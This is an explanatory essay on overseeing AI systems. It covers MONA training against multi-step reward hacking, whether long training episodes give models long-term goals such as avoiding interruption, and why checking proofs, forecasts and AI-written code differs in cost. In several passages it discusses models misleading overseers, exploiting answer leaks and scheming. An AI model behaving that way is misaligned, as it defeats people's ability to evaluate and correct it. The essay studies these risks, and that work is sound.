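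Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this claim. Suppose an expert estimates, for every available action, how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. If those estimates are accurate, a model that always takes the action with the highest estimate does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert might have a 60% chance of success alone, but recognise that an unusual first step would raise it to 70%. A model trained with MONA takes that step, which it would never do if it only imitated the expert. The proof doesn't apply when the expert can't judge the step accurately, which is the situation Byrnes describes.

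To help an overseer who lacks context, the researchers suggest letting the model explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer decides, though this gives the model another way to mislead the overseer within that step. In the discussion below the post, one of them also suggests showing the overseer the history of the attempt and the immediate result of each action. If the overseer mistakenly approved a click on the wrong link while an agent was booking a restaurant, the overseer would probably notice and approve of going back. This would help less with the bolts, since the supplier's answer doesn't show whether it was worth asking.

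Filan proposed an experiment that could measure the loss of ability. The overseer would be a Go program about as good as a strong amateur, and a developer would use MONA to train a new program and see how far it surpassed the overseer. Go has an exact measure of success, so the developer could judge the result without relying on the overseer's opinion. The aeroplane problem would need another test, in which the model, during a long project, learned things the overseer did not know. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tasks had only two steps, and the overseer could judge the first one without any background.

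Another participant asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked so well. One of the researchers answered that multi-step reward hacking was still rare in early 2025, and that MONA usually lowers the score a developer can measure. It improves the result only when that score is a poor guide to what the developer wants. The team therefore recommended MONA only for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

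### Whether long episodes create long-term goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether training on long episodes makes a model more likely to acquire long-term goals, a question that applies even if the overseer can judge every result perfectly. A model that gets all its rewards within a minute gains nothing in training from having goals for next month, whereas one rewarded for month-long projects has reason to make plans, save resources and avoid interruption. Its goals might then extend beyond the end of the project, because nothing in training would penalise that.

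Farquhar and colleagues make the related argument that rewards for distant outcomes strengthen the incentive to pursue subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources or influence. MONA removes this incentive from training because it gives an action no credit for the later rewards it makes possible. If long episodes do create long-term goals, that would be a reason to shorten the time span over which training optimises rewards, even on tasks that need little compute to train on and are easy to check.

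Byrnes doubts that short-sighted training would prevent a model from forming long-term goals. An overseer approves a step partly because of its likely consequences, so a model has to consider those consequences to predict whether the overseer will approve. A model with long-term goals might do this well, and training would then strengthen those goals. Training would discourage the model from sacrificing approval now to advance its goals later, but the model might not do this until it was in a situation unlike any in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could acquire such goals and choose a step that commits its later actions to them.

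The MONA experiments measured the models' behavior but not their goals. To answer Carlsmith's question, a developer could train copies of one model on the same tasks, varying how many earlier steps each reward reinforces. Each copy would then choose between a reward now and a larger one after the task ends. If the copies whose rewards reinforced more steps gave up more of the immediate reward, that would be evidence that long episodes encourage long-term goals.

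## Proofs, forecasts and code review, where doing and checking take different amounts of time

MONA depends on an overseer recognising good steps that they might never have thought of. How much easier it is to recognise good work than to produce it varies widely from task to task. A lock with 20 ten-digit dials has $10^{20}$ combinations, so nobody could open it by guessing, but anyone given the right combination can confirm it in a minute. The time it takes to do a piece of work doesn't determine how long it takes to judge. A mathematical proof can take years to find and much less time to check, while a forecast can be made in minutes but take a long time to judge. In code review, each change is small, but there can be too many of them to check.

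### A 17-million-line proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than 20 years. Volunteers certified it as correct the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

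They could do this because nobody had to read the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker confirms that the rule applies, but it doesn't have to choose the next step, which is the hard part of finding a proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

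A file can also pass a checker for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics, so the volunteers looked for those too:

- The author could have added the desired result as an assumption. The volunteers found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Code hidden in the files could have interfered with the checking. They exported the proof as plain data, about 62 gigabytes of it, and ran the checkers on that.
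- The checker could have had a bug, as Lean's own did earlier in 2026. They used several checkers written independently in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

### What a person still has to confirm

A checker establishes that a proof proves the statement in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n$ at least 3,

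$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the mistake by requiring positive numbers, but typed $a$ twice, so the statement became $a^n + a^n \neq c^n$. This follows quickly from the fact that the $n$th root of 2 is irrational. The checker would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think the file proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

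For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the check was easy. The formal statement is two lines long: if $\zeta(s) = 0$, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of $-2, -4, -6, \dots$, then the real part of $s$ is one half. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already examined Mathlib's version carefully, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

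Other statements take much longer to check. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 crucial lines. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, 5,600 lines would take 56 hours, whether the proof had a thousand lines or 17 million. The amount of human checking therefore depends on how many new definitions the statement needs, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

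People also have to check that a file covers the claim in the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything.

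A checker helps with training as well as oversight, because it can test each intermediate result as soon as the model writes it. But it may not be clear until the end of the attempt whether a correct result is useful. A model could prove a thousand correct lemmas that don't help prove the theorem. A quick check therefore removes only part of the credit-assignment problem, and each attempt can still take hours of computing.

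Formal proofs have also become much faster to produce. According to Hales, the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both projects translated known proofs into formal language, which is easier than finding a new proof.

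### A forecast that takes minutes to make

A forecaster can read about a question and settle on a probability in a few minutes, but may have to wait months to find out what happens. The task involves very few decisions and a long feedback delay.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI forecasting systems (bots) and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

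The summer questions ran from May to August, and the results came out on December 1. The spring questions covered events up to May, and Wilson's analysis of them, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), appeared in September. An evaluator has to wait just as long to learn how well the newest model forecasts.

Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence of how good any one forecast was. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Ann says 70% and Ben says 60%. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

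| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Ben (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Ann is the better forecaster, but Ben gets the better score 30% of the time. The difference between their scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.092, and its average is only 0.01. For the average to stand out from luck by two standard errors, the number of independent questions has to be about

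$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

The professionals answered 99 questions in the spring contest, so at that rate telling Ann from Ben would take more than three seasons. A trainer would face the same noise when deciding which of two forecasts to reward. This noise comes from the world, unlike the artificial noise in the handwritten-digit experiment, and would remain even if forecasting took a single step.

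### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can avoid the wait in training by using past questions that resolved after the model's pretraining data ends. They give the model only information from before the date of the forecast and score its probability against the known outcome, so feedback takes seconds. This doesn't make oversight of new forecasts any quicker, because someone deciding today whether to rely on the model's forecast for next year can't yet check it against the outcome.

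The main danger is that the answer leaks. A news page dated before the event may contain a sentence that its editors added afterwards, or the pretraining data may include a few recent documents. Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. If Ben saw the answer to one question in ten and scored a perfect zero on it, his average would fall from 0.22 to about 0.20, and he would appear better than Ann. Training would then reward the model for finding leaks instead of forecasting well.

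The choice of questions can also bias the model. Many questions written from old news reports will be about things that happened, because the news covers events such as resignations and rarely reports uneventful days. A model trained on them will predict "yes" too often. Outcomes can also be correlated. Fifty questions about the effects of one election provide much less training signal than fifty unrelated ones, because a single surprise can decide them all.

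Old questions don't solve the problem of very long forecasts either. If a model's data ends in June and training takes place in December, the usable questions cover at most six months. To practise forecasting five years ahead, the model would have to know nothing about the last five years. A developer could train such a model by leaving out everything written in that time, but the longer the forecast, the less training data would remain.

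The bots improved rapidly despite slow feedback in the contests. Wilson's scores can't separate gains from practice on old questions from gains due to better general models.

### Code changes that arrive faster than people can review them

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

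Because the developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rose by 50% and those colleagues' output rose by 20% over the same months, the estimated effect of AI is the ratio, $1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25$, or a 25% gain.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing colleagues, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5-fold to each developer's own use of AI, though this estimate is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't hit the target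 by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the reported percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

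| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes, but the number that nobody looked at rose about ninefold. Task length can't explain this, because a 61-line change is short. AI had made changes much quicker to write without making people correspondingly quicker at reading them.

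The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is some evidence that the company didn't need all the human review it had given up, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody will understand in two years. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects. They also found that, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. If the new code has hidden faults, the company will learn about them long after the review, so a short task can have a long feedback delay too.

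### Carlsmith's argument about checking

Carlsmith uses the difference between producing and checking to argue that some long-term work doesn't require an AI with long-term goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but has no idea how:

1. An AI suggests a plan, and then further steps as events unfold.
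2. The person rewards each suggestion immediately, according to how good it looks.
3. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars.

The person reaches a distant goal they couldn't have reached alone, although the AI acts only to get its next reward. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research could work the same way, with models looking for bugs, running short experiments and testing security under fairly quick supervision. He argues that if the person makes mistakes, the likely result is plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for the AI to take power.

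As with MONA, this works only if the person can recognise a good step. Checking that a step is legal may take a lawyer an afternoon. Judging whether it will make money requires a forecast, which the person may not be able to check for a year. Carlsmith's example assumes that the person can judge this, so it shows that long-term work can be easy to supervise, but not how often it is.

Some evidence suggests that how quickly a task can be checked matters more than its length for what models learn to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizons. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A program can also score the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, but progress there hadn't sped up. Epoch AI suggests that this is because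 WeirdML gives models only five tries and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on, though there was also little early data. Quick checking may therefore help only when developers train for that kind of work.

The essay *takes on automating alignment* argues that models do well on long tasks when they can see a score improving. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which models outperformed human researchers on a safety problem by trying one idea after another. The essay's author thinks the humans might have done better than the models if they had run the same number of experiments.

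The table compares proofs, forecasts and code changes with a simulated year in Vending-Bench and with a business strategy, one of Carlsmith's examples of work that is hard to evaluate. The times for the strategy are rough guesses.

| Work | Time to do | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Unsolved for 167 years | Minutes for a program, a day for the community |
| Forecast | Minutes | Months |
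| Code change | Hours at most | Short for one, too long for all of them |
| Simulated year of running a vending machine | 5 to 10 hours | Seconds for the final balance, 50 to 100 hours for the agent's conduct |
| Business strategy | Weeks | Years |

Time to do the work is a poor guide to time to check it.

### Work that has no cheap check

The strongest objection to relying on easy checks is that much of the most important work looks more like the business strategy than the proof. A developer could choose tasks with quick, reliable scores and still have no way to judge a research direction or a safety policy. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, takes this problem seriously and sorts research by how people evaluate it:

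- In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record here, because they can run further experiments and check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue. They often go on disagreeing, and no result arrives to settle the matter.

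This ordering has little to do with task length. A philosopher can write an argument in an afternoon that others still dispute a century later. In METR's tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year-long laboratory project, by contrast, may end in a measurement that anyone with the equipment can repeat.

Waiting for real results would settle some disputes, but Carlsmith notes that such results take a long time to arrive and are few in number to train on. A company that tries one strategy a year gets ten results in a decade, far fewer than the 340 needed to separate Ann from Ben.

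Some safety questions can't be settled by waiting for the outcome. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about. The evidence may also be less varied than it looks, because automated researchers with the same training can make the same mistakes. If each of five independent checks misses a problem 10% of the time, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all have the same blind spot, they could all miss it once in ten.

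When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can judge the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how reliable their other work has been. People likewise trust a forecaster's prediction for next year because of their record on earlier questions. But a record supports that trust only if the new questions resemble the old ones. A model that has done well on hundreds of six-month forecasts may be no good at choosing a research programme for the next ten years.

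Carlsmith proposes automating the research that people can evaluate well and using it to improve how they evaluate the rest. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on whether listening to two models debate helps people reach the right answer. Such experiments are easiest where someone already knows the answer. In philosophy or long-term strategy, researchers would find it much harder to tell whether the debate had led people to the truth or only to agreement.
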